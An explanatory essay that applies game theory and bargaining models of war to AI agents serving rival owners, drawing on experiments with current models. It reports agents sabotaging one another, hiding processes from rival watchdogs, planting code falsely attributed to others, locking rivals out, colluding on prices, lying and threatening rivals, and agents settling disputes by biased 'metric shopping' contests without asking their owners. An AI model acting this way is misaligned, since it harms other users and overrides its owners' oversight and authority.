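# Conflict and Deterrence Among Autonomous Agents With Rival Owners

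## Agents, owners and opposed goals

Autonomous agents carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, and they increasingly work alongside agents that serve other people. Suppose four programmers share a code repository that will freeze for a release in a few hours. Each has a faulty change to repair and merge before the deadline, and each has assigned the work to an agent. A change must pass automated tests before it can be merged, and the agents share only one or two test machines. There is not enough time for all four changes, so at least one programmer will miss the release.

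*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) turns this situation into a test for AI models. It scores each group by the value of the changes that reached the release, as a share of what the best feasible schedule would have delivered. Four separate agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 81%, even though they could leave comments for one another, while a single agent serving all four programmers scored 92%. The separate agents rarely merged the most valuable changes first. In a small number of further runs, a lead agent announced at the start that the lowest-ranked change would have to wait. One programmer still lost out, but the agents no longer had to work out which one, and the team's score rose to 97%.

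An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps without instructions for each step. Many current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes these agents as working in a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Self-driving cars and chess engines run such loops too. By the broad definition above, a bacterium that swims towards food is also an agent, although it plans nothing in the ordinary sense.

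An agent's owner, called the "principal" in much of the literature, is the person, company or state for whose purposes the agent acts and who can, in principle, stop it. Stopping it may be difficult in practice, since a company that releases an engineered microbe into a field cannot recall it the way a programmer closes a session. Ownership matters because an owner shared by two agents can overrule both. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed coordination protocol, describes two coding agents that have full editing rights over one repository, where no one has authority over both. They may overwrite each other's work or produce a merged program that looks plausible but is internally inconsistent. A common authority is also missing when residents' smart-home agents disagree about the heating, or when rival firms' agents negotiate over supplies.

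Goals are opposed when they cannot all succeed, so that one owner's success is another's loss. Scarcity is enough to cause this, even when nobody is hostile. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of appointment slots, which the agents of well-resourced users might consistently monopolise. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that even perfectly loyal agents can end up in conflict if their owners' interests diverge.

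Two agents can have completely opposed goals while their owners still share an interest in avoiding a fight. Suppose one test slot remains before the freeze, and it is worth 10 to each of two owners. If one agent takes it unopposed, the owners get 10 and 0. If the agents fight over it, perhaps by killing each other's jobs, and each side loses 3 in the fight, the winner ends up with 7 and the loser with −3. Whoever wins, both owners would have preferred the same result without the fight. Similarly, a program may have to be written in one language or another, with no compromise available, as in Anthropic's experiment with clashing coding agents, but every owner still loses if the agents wreck the server.

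*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats pure conflict, in which two antagonists' interests are completely opposed, as a special case that would arise in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else. It views most conflicts as bargaining situations. A successful labour strike, for example, does not ruin the employer, and the threat of a strike may succeed without one taking place. The idea is less obvious than it sounds. In a later preface, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, had always assumed that conflict and common interest were separable until he read the book.

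In a mixed-motive situation, the parties' interests partly clash and partly coincide. Hammond and colleagues think the vast majority of real strategic interactions are of this kind. The strength of the parties' shared interest in peace depends on how much they would lose in a fight. An owner whose agent fights overnight on cheap computing time may hardly notice the bill, and then that shared interest is weak.

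### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents can fail in different ways that call for different remedies. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, sort these failures by whether cooperation is desirable in the setting and whether the agents have the same objectives.

Miscoordination occurs when agents reach a bad outcome even though they would all have preferred the same better one. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Although the two models had the same aim, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

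Conflict arises when the agents' objectives differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning some other outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The fight over the test slot is a conflict in this sense, because both owners would do better with 10 and 0 than with 7 and −3. So is the outcome when fishing fleets empty a lake without attacking one another. The more common meaning is narrower: costly action that agents take against one another because their goals differ.

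Collusion is cooperation between agents when the rest of us want them to compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight selling agents with identical wholesale costs. Agents given a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. Reid and colleagues caution that words like "collude" describe a pattern of behaviour here and do not imply human-like intent.

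The categories are hard to separate in practice. The poor merge order in the release test looks like miscoordination. But in a related test by Paliskara and colleagues, agents shared a computing budget, and those running some GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, which is much closer to conflict. Runs with interference usually had a higher group score than runs of the same scenario without it, even though some users had their jobs cancelled.

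Training that prevents one failure can also encourage another. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to defer to other agents makes large-scale collusion more likely, while training them to compete encourages conflict and exploitation. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, the model began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. The behaviour disappeared in a later model, for which Anthropic left out both that training and some business-specific training.

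Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors that underlie the three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics (such as feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has but its members lack), and multi-agent security.

### Three games

Game theory reduces such situations to players, the moves open to each, and a payoff for every combination of moves. In the tables below, player A chooses the row and player B the column, and each cell gives A's payoff first. An equilibrium is a combination of moves where no player can gain by changing only their own move, though it need not be a good outcome for anyone.

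The prisoner's dilemma models the overuse of something shared. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. With two such assistants, and illustrative numbers, the game looks like this:

| | B books one table | B books everything |
|---|---|---|
| **A books one table** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A books everything** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

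A does better by booking everything whether B books one table (5 against 3) or everything (1 against 0). The same holds for B, so both book everything and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by booking one table. Something similar happened when Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. They flooded the queue with automated requests, and in one run 2.4 million requests produced 117 accepted jobs.

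The prisoner's dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The players did not settle into constantly making the selfish move, called defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash objected that this showed little about a single round, because repetition changes the game. A player who expects to meet the other again can respond to earlier moves, including by retaliating.

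The game of Chicken models a standoff over something only one side can have, where a collision is worse than giving way. Two drivers heading for the same gap are the usual example, and two armed drones contesting the same airspace are another.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **A holds firm** | 4, 0 | −4, −4 |

Here each player's best reply is to yield if the other holds firm and to hold firm if the other yields. This gives two equilibria, one favouring each player, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which will occur. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. If B holds firm with probability *q*, A expects 2 − 2*q* from yielding and 4 − 8*q* from holding firm. These are equal when *q* is 1/3, so if both play this way they collide one time in nine. In this model, making collisions worse makes them rarer but doesn't eliminate them.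 Lowering the payoff from a collision from −4 to −10 reduces *q* to 1/6 and the chance of a collision to one in 36.

The stag hunt models a lack of trust. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. The payoffs here are those in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, with the moves relabelled for two agents that have been sabotaging each other and might now stop:

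| | B stands down | B stays on guard |
|---|---|---|
| **A stands down** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A stays on guard** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual trust and mutual suspicion are both equilibria, and both agents prefer trust. But standing down yields A 2 if B also stands down and 0 if B doesn't, while staying on guard yields 1 either way. A should therefore stand down only if the chance that B will do the same is above one half. As a result, two agents with no wish to fight can stay on guard indefinitely.

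The right remedy depends on which game the parties are playing. In a stag hunt, reassurance may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, it isn't, because grabbing is the better choice even against a partner who is certain to hold back, so the payoffs have to change. In chicken, a player who visibly cannot yield wins, unless the other player visibly cannot yield either. A change in how harmful fighting is can also turn one game into another. If the payoff when both sides book everything falls from 1 to −1 in the restaurant payoff table, booking everything is no longer the best reply to an opponent who does so, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken.

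### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is one way to change the payoffs. It prevents an action by making the expected loss from it exceed the expected gain. Deterrence by denial blocks the action or its benefits, as when permissions on a test machine stop one user's agent from killing another user's jobs. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. Compellence uses a threat to make another party do something or give something up, such as withdrawing a running job.

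The terms "denial" and "punishment" come from Cold War strategy. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography, traces their first joint definition to 1960. In the tradition that followed, as *Legacies Worth Considering* explains, successful deterrence depends above all on the adversary's psychology, and theorists usually assume a rational adversary who weighs likely gains and losses. That assumption needs care when applied to software agents. Reid and colleagues observe that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. A threat of punishment may have to reach the owner to have any effect, whereas blocking an agent's access works regardless of what the agent expects.

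### Where such agents operate

Agents with different owners already meet most visibly in code repositories. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's Claude Code alone would write at least 20% of daily commits (saved changes to code) by the end of 2026. They also list products that let several people's agents fill one grocery or restaurant cart, or work in one team's chat channel. In consultations with a selection of companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The agents met through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Management can stop all the agents inside one company, but companies that share a marketplace depend on agreed rules, and no central authority governs agents on the open internet.

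Hammond and colleagues report that AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars. Simpler programs have set prices for years. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations, which suggests the programs had learned not to undercut each other. AI systems also recommend actions to battlefield commanders, and the American company Palantir has built military planning tools on language models.

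Ecosystems are the oldest setting, and most of the agents in them have no owner. Bacteria release toxins against rival strains, and animals fight over food and territory. John Maynard Smith and George Price began applying game theory to such contests in 1973, and biologists call the game of chicken hawk–dove. The payoffs are offspring, so a strategy spreads or dies out without any animal having to calculate its payoff. An engineered strain has an owner, but it must still compete with ownerless organisms.

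## Why agents fight when a settlement would leave both better off

If two agents can foresee how much a fight would harm them, they have a reason to settle beforehand on roughly the terms it would produce. The same reasoning applies to states, yet they still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that two sides can both expect to gain from fighting while a deal exists that would give each of them more. He therefore found it incomplete to explain a war, as is common, by saying that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, and he asked what stops rational parties from finding such a deal or keeping to it.

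### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B dispute 100 hours on a shared computing cluster. If they fight, the winner takes all 100 hours. A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 hours by fighting, win or lose.

A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and should refuse any smaller share. B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so B should be willing to leave A as much as 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70, the bargaining range, is better for both than fighting. If they settle on 60 for A and 40 for B, each gets 10 more than it could expect from a fight.

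More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, both prefer a settlement that gives A between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so a stronger A gets better terms but the range is no narrower. With a prize worth 100 and costs of 10 each, a 90% chance of winning gives a range of 80 to 100. Settlements are easier to miss when fighting costs less. If A's chance of winning is 60% and fighting costs each side only 1, the range shrinks to between 59 and 61, and a small error about the odds is enough to miss it.

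The result assumes that the prize is divisible and that the parties do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. It also assumes they recognise that there is one true probability of A winning, even if they estimate it differently. Fearon thought these assumptions fairly weak, which is why the frequency of war needs explaining.

### Private information

Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 80%, while B believes A's chance is only 40%. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting and won't accept less. B thinks its own chance is 60%, expects 60 − 10 = 50, and won't leave A more than 50. No division satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 40 points and the two costs add up to only 20. If A's true chance is 60%, any share for A between 50 and 70 would still have been better for both than fighting.

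The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If A and B are rational but disagree about the odds, each must know something the other doesn't. Perhaps A has found a flaw in the cluster's scheduler and B has secretly hardened its jobs against interference. If they pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and could settle.

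Neither agent can settle the matter by telling the truth, because the other has no reason to believe it. If B could get better terms by saying its defences are strong, it would say so even if they were weak, so A learns nothing from the claim. Showing A the defences might be more convincing, but it may also show A how to get past them. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by describing its forces, because Russia would have discounted the description, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan.

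A fight can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning is 60%, but A doesn't know whether B would lose 10 or 30 in the fighting itself. A makes one demand, which B must accept or fight. B will accept a demand of 70 in either case, but will accept 90 only if it would lose 30 by fighting. If B fights, A expects to get 50. So if A thinks B's higher loss is more likely than not, A expects more from demanding 90, and sometimes that demand will start a fight.

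Risky actions are more believable than announcements. A state that mobilises its troops shows some willingness to fight, since a less determined state might not take the risk. But mobilising can itself bring on the war. In July 1914, German leaders dismissed Russia's verbal warnings as bluster, and by the time Russia took steps risky enough to be credible, it had become much harder to back down.

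Hammond and colleagues argue that these bargaining failures come from the parties' incentives, so more capable AI may not remove them. Experiments with current models also suggest that giving agents more information can worsen the outcome. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents running the same model negotiate the price of one item. In one condition, the agents knew only whether a price existed that would benefit both. In another, they knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact valuation. An equal split of the gains scored 1 and a failure to agree scored 0. With up to six messages, exact information raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered that of xAI's Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17.

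In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, Erdogan and colleagues found that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders ranked. When the agents knew everyone's exact values and costs, the figure fell to 64.1%, because they held out for prices that the other side wouldn't meet. In Fearon's simplest model, parties with complete information always settle, but these agents often did worse when they had it. However, they could only lose a deal, not attack each other.

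### Disclosure with conditions

Being able to prove their strength is sometimes enough to resolve agents' uncertainty about one another. The strongest agent has every reason to reveal its strength. The next strongest then does the same to avoid being mistaken for a weaker one, and so on, until the others take silence as a sign of weakness. Game theorists call this unravelling. It can fail when the proof also reveals something dangerous.

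DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example in which one country doesn't know whether its rival's army is weak or strong. The rival also has a weak point in one of two places, and the country doesn't know which. Suppose a sneak attack on the right place would gain the attacker 5 and an attack on the wrong place would lose it 8. If each place is equally likely, the attacker would lose 1.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. But if the rival lets inspectors in to see how strong its army is, they will also find the weak point, and a sneak attack would then gain the attacker 5. A strong rival may therefore keep the inspectors out and end up in a war that its strength, if known, would have prevented.

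DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each party hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other party's device. A party's program reveals all its private information only if the other program is bound to the agreed settlement, including a promise not to exploit any weak point it learns about. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each party at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it, including every outcome that meets this condition without waste.

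Software seems better suited to this than governments are, because a program can be inspected in a way that a cabinet cannot. But current systems lack these abilities. An owner can publish an agent's code, but the other side still has to verify that the agent is running it. Even a language model's complete code and weights would not readily show how far it would go in a dispute.

The promise not to exploit the information is also hard to enforce. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces this difficulty to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described: buyers want to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. The problem is especially severe among AI agents, according to the paper, because they can process and exploit information at scale. Conditional disclosure therefore works only between parties that can already make binding commitments,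 and being unable to make them is itself a cause of conflict.

### Shifting power

Two parties can know everything about each other and still fight if one is about to become stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out the general condition. A modified version of the cluster example can illustrate it. Suppose the 100 hours recur every month and the winner of a fight controls the cluster from then on. Fighting permanently damages the cluster, leaving only 80 usable hours a month. A has a 60% chance of winning today, but an upgrade next month will raise B's chance from 40% to 70%.

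If A fights now, it can expect 60% of 80 hours a month, or 48. If it waits, B will be able to expect 70% of 80, or 56, by fighting, so B will accept no less. That leaves A at most 44. The most B can offer A for waiting is all 100 hours in the first month. A then has to choose between 48 hours every month and 100 hours once followed by 44 a month. If the arrangement lasts longer than fourteen months, fighting gives A more in total.

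Both agents would do better with a permanent even split, which gives each of them 50, than with a fight now, which gives A an expected 48 and B an expected 32. But A knows that B can demand 56 once it has its upgrade, so A can't rely on B's promise to keep to the even split, even if B means it today.

When the parties care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys and Δ is the increase in the rising party's chance of winning. The example meets this condition because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If the upgrade had raised B's chance only to 60%, the left side would be 0.16, so the condition would fail and A could wait.

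Fearon points out that the declining party in this situation fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. This explanation doesn't depend on uncertainty, so it helps explain cases that private information explains poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength. Powell thinks the inability to commit explains such long wars better than private information does.

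An advantage from striking first can likewise prevent a settlement. Suppose it again costs each side 10 to fight over a single prize of 100, and A's chance of winning is 75% if it attacks first but 50% if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least 65, and B only if A's share is at most 60, so no division satisfies both. Two agents could be in this position if each can disable the other's jobs before the other reacts. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement between states, since the European powers had been at peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

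Agents may also fight when the thing in dispute would give whoever gets it more power in later bargaining. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Administrator rights on a shared server might pose the same problem for agents, since whoever gains them can dictate how the server's resources are divided next.

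The commitment problem could well be worse among software agents. An army takes years to build, but an owner can replace an agent's model overnight, and rivals may not learn how much stronger the agent has become until they meet it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects power shifts to be a major cause of any conflict between humans and AI systems, because more data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability. Goldstein proposes capping these improvements. Fearon's remedy is for the rising party to give away some of its new strength, as European states did when they let rivals take compensating territory. In the cluster example, B could share its upgrade with A.

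Owners face the problem too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI and wants to convince a rival that it won't abuse that advantage. If the rival isn't convinced, it may attack before the state gains the advantage.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some prizes, such as the last test slot before a release, can't be split. Fearon listed indivisible stakes as a third possible cause of war but thought them less important than private information or the inability to commit. Even when a prize can't be split, the party that gets it can pay the other, concede on another issue or take turns. Mafia families have reportedly drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them. The war of 1870 between France and Prussia arose from a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in principle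 have taken turns as king, but custom made that unthinkable.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility isn't a separate cause of fighting. If A and B fight over an indivisible prize worth 100, and A has a 60% chance of winning but each side loses 10 by fighting, the fight is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. A lottery that gives A the prize with a 60% chance is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both should prefer it. But if A loses the lottery, it has nothing, and a fight is still worth 50 to it. The obstacle is again that the agents can't commit to accepting the result.

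Software weakens this cause more than the others, because programs can run a fair draw without a trusted referee. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that two countries could let one run of a war simulator they both trust decide who gets a territory. A simple draw needs only cryptography. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The sender fixes a value without revealing it and can't change it afterwards. To run a 60–40 draw, each agent seals a random digit from 0 to 9. Once both digits are sealed, the agents open the envelopes and add the digits. A wins if the last digit of the sum is 0 to 5, and B wins if it is 6 to 9. Neither can rig the result, because neither knows the other's digit when it chooses its own. An agent that refuses to open its envelope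 must forfeit, or it could back out after seeing that it had lost.

The agents still have to agree on the odds of the draw, which brings back the problem of private information, and something has to make the loser comply. On a shared test machine, the scheduler can easily enforce the result by giving the slot to the winner, but two drones contesting the same airspace have no scheduler to do this.

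### Authority to settle

Fearon's model treats each side as a single actor that makes the decisions, bears the costs and keeps or breaks its word. An agent and its owner divide these roles. Suppose B's owner would leave A up to 70 hours but has authorised B to concede only 45. A wants at least 50, so the agents reach a deadlock that their owners would have avoided. B's owner may have set the limit carelessly or as a bargaining tactic, and A has no way to know which.

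A deal between agents is also worth little if an owner can cancel it. Powell compares a peaceful settlement to arbitration, which spares both sides the expense of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. Diplomats face the same difficulty, so they consult their governments before agreeing. An agent can consult its owner too, but the owner may be asleep, and a long wait loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

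Some owners have authorised their agents in advance to make deals. In Project Deal, a week-long experiment that Anthropic ran in December 2025, about seventy people told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell and on what terms, then left the agents to negotiate. Erdogan and colleagues report that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and that participants then met to exchange the goods. These were voluntary trades among colleagues who would have lost little by walking away, so they don't show that owners would honour a painful concession.

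This kind of authority also requires an owner to give the agent information that a rival could exploit. A buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000 has to tell the agent that limit so that it knows when to walk away. If the seller's agent discovers the limit, it can demand nearly $1,000. Withholding the limit avoids this risk, but the buyer's agent may then reject a deal the buyer would have accepted.

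The agent may also weigh the losses from a fight differently from its owner. If both agents in the first example ignored the 10 hours each side would lose by fighting, A's agent would accept no less than 60 hours and B's would concede no more, so the range of possible settlements would shrink from 20 hours to a single point. Fearon deliberately left out leaders who start wars and leave other people to bear the losses, though he acknowledged that they matter in practice. This omission may be more serious for software, since an agent bears none of the losses itself and counts them only if its training or instructions lead it to.

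### Whether advanced AI systems would still fight

In a 2020 agenda written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, Clifton applies Fearon's account to AI systems powerful enough to transform the economy. Clifton sets aside indivisible stakes for the reasons Powell gave and treats private information and weak commitment as the most plausible causes of conflict. Clifton expects machine intelligence to change how well parties can make binding commitments, redesign themselves or build successors, and predict one another, and warns that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable.

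In the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, would avoid costly conflict on its own. One essay in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, begins with reasons for optimism. AGIs might let a rival inspect copies of them, with the copies reporting back only what was needed to reach a deal. They might also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

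The essay then gives several reasons they might fight anyway. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and a system that stops to do so may fall behind its rivals. Agents may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect an opponent or redesign themselves. A very complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarise, so others could discover it only through computationally demanding simulations. And two parties that can bind themselves may make incompatible commitments before either knows what the other has done.

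Partial progress in commitment and disclosure may even make conflict worse. Clifton notes that if threats become somewhat more credible, parties may make them more often and end up carrying out more of them.

Some systems might also care less about avoiding a fight. Suppose each agent in the first example subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. A now needs about 57 hours to prefer peace, and B will concede no more than about 63, so the range of settlements both would accept shrinks from 20 hours to less than 7. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, only an exact 60–40 split remains. The essay suggests that training could produce this kind of spite by selecting agents for how well they do relative to their opponents, since an agent can then improve its ranking by harming others even when doing so lowers its own payoff.

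### Objections to the rational model

All of this assumes that the parties weigh their expected gains and losses consistently, which current agents may not do. Clifton concedes that systems with humans in the loop or produced by opaque training may follow a mix of rules of thumb. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, cites research in which language-model agents were more eager than people to reach agreement, which made bargaining more efficient but potentially less equal. It also cites research in which agents did better as buyers than as suppliers. Erdogan and colleagues found that different models moved in opposite directions when given the same markets and the same information, so payoffs and information alone can't predict what an agent will do.

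Even for rational parties, the model only partly explains why fights happen. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since private information is almost always present and most disputes still end without fighting. On this view, explaining why one particular dispute turned into a war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had anticipated part of this objection, accepting that constant features of world politics can't explain why one bargain fails and another succeeds. In practice, the model is useful for comparing situations. It implies that fights are more likely where the parties lose little by fighting, where power is changing quickly and where striking first gives an advantage, and owners can check for all of these before they deploy an agent.

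A settlement within the bargaining range also need not be fair. If A would win 99% of the time and lose only 0.5 by fighting, it will insist on at least 98.5 of the 100. A peaceful settlement still exists, but it leaves B with at most 1.5. Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power because a much stronger party has little to lose from a fight and little reason to bargain.

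## What AI agents do when their instructions clash

Agents that meet by accident on a shared system may not know who their rivals are or what those rivals want, although bargaining models usually assume that each side knows both. Anthropic had seen a situation like this in real use and recreated it for its August 2026 study of groups of agents.

### Three agents and one backend

Each episode involved three copies of the same Claude model, each working on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of a web service that users don't see. The researchers told each copy to rewrite this backend in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and did not tell it about the other copies. They ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

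Only one version could serve as the backend, so an agent that installed its own work displaced a rival's. To each agent, it looked as if its progress kept disappearing. Every model in the test quickly concluded that someone was impeding it on purpose, though the cause could have been a faulty script or a colleague with a different assignment. The agents then began to sabotage one another while guarding their own work.

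The sabotage grew more aggressive. Agents wrote programs that repeatedly searched for rival processes and shut them down. They also tried to hide from their rivals' programs. One agent running Opus 4.6 planned to make its software look like a competitor's so that the competitor's watchdog would leave it alone. Another, running Opus 4.8, gave its sabotage script a harmless-sounding name. Some agents planted malicious code that appeared to come from someone else. In a three-sided fight, this could lead to retaliation against an agent that had done nothing. In many episodes, one agent finally shut the others out by disabling their accounts or removing their administrative rights.

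An agent running Mythos Preview wrote that a lockout would be very aggressive and could harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. Any of the three agents could have reasoned the same way, and the first to act would win, which is the first-strike advantage that Fearon described among states.

The agents lacked much simpler information than states on the verge of war do. Unlike a state that boasts of its strength, an agent that says its owner asked for Go has little reason to lie, and the Go code it keeps installing supports the claim. Communication should therefore help more here than it does between such states.

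### Force, passivity and truce

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up and refused to take part, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes never settled.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved at the four-hour limit. Anthropic attributes this to the two models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce.

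Truces became possible when agents recognised that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. In many of these episodes, the agents left messages in shared files or in the notes attached to code changes. They apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the clash and asked for a human to step in. An agent running Opus 4.8 praised its peers' integrity and added, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", meaning a background program it had hidden from them.

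The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The locked-out agent's owner would still have lost the time before the truce. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict productively, and it concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating. They can also take forceful action sooner.

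These reversals are hard to explain if an agent cares only about finishing its own task, because an agent that has shut out both rivals has won and has no reason to let them back in. Something in the models' training presumably led them to give weight to the other agents or their users, although the experiment can't show what.

### Settlements that the owners never approved

An agent that stands down and asks for help leaves the decision to the owners. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents instead proposed a tournament to decide for themselves. They measured how well the backend performed in each language and let the winner have the codebase.

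In one episode, the agent working in Rust wrote that Rust would probably win such a contest, and called the proposal self-serving but principled. It then looked for performance measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up on what their users had asked for.

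Rivals might accept a contest that favors one of them because even the disadvantaged owners can expect more from it than from a fight. Suppose a backend in an owner's preferred language is worth 9 to that owner, a working backend in another language is worth 3, and a wrecked server is worth nothing. If three agents are equally likely to win, the contest is worth 5 to each owner on average. If the choice of measures gives Rust an 80% chance and each of the other two 10%, the contest is worth 7.8 to the Rust owner and 3.6 to each of the others. Those two owners get less than they would from a fair contest, but more than they would from a fight that destroys the server.

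The contest worked much like Powell's lottery for a prize that can't be divided, except that the losers abided by the result even though nothing bound them to it.

However, the agents were risking something that belonged to their owners. One owner may have chosen Go because nobody on the team could maintain a Rust program. A speed test would not have measured this, and the agent conceded without asking its owner. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, raises this problem in its title. Anthropic describes a wider trade-off, in which the benefits of autonomy come at the expense of oversight and corrigibility, meaning people's ability to correct or stop a system. It wants agents to work unsupervised but to recognise when to stop and defer to a human.

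Deferring would have been better here, since one message from a person with authority over all three tasks could have ended the dispute. If a release were only minutes away, a contest might serve the owners better than a delay, but they should then approve the method and the measures in advance.

### What a staged clash can establish

The researchers gave the agents instructions that could not all be carried out, so the experiment can't show how often such clashes arise in ordinary work. They also gave the agents enough access to lock one another out. If the server had let agents propose changes but not touch one another's accounts, the same models would have had to settle the conflict another way. The study does show that the agents turned to sabotage without being told to, and that they could also make peace on their own.

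The results are also limited because all three agents were copies of one model, so an agent inclined to apologise was dealing with two others that were probably inclined to accept apologies. The 98% truce rate therefore doesn't show what would happen if Mythos 5 met another company's model, or even an older Claude. Two models with different habits might misread each other for longer, or one might exploit the other's willingness to stand down.

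### The supposed war among Wikipedia's bots

Researchers disagreed about how to recognise conflict between programs years before language models could write code. Wikipedia has long used bots, simple programs that make repetitive edits such as repairing links. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied the bots' edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, which are edits that undo an earlier edit. On the English-language Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while a human editor reverted other humans about 3 times. They described the bots' reverts as sterile fights that sometimes lasted years.

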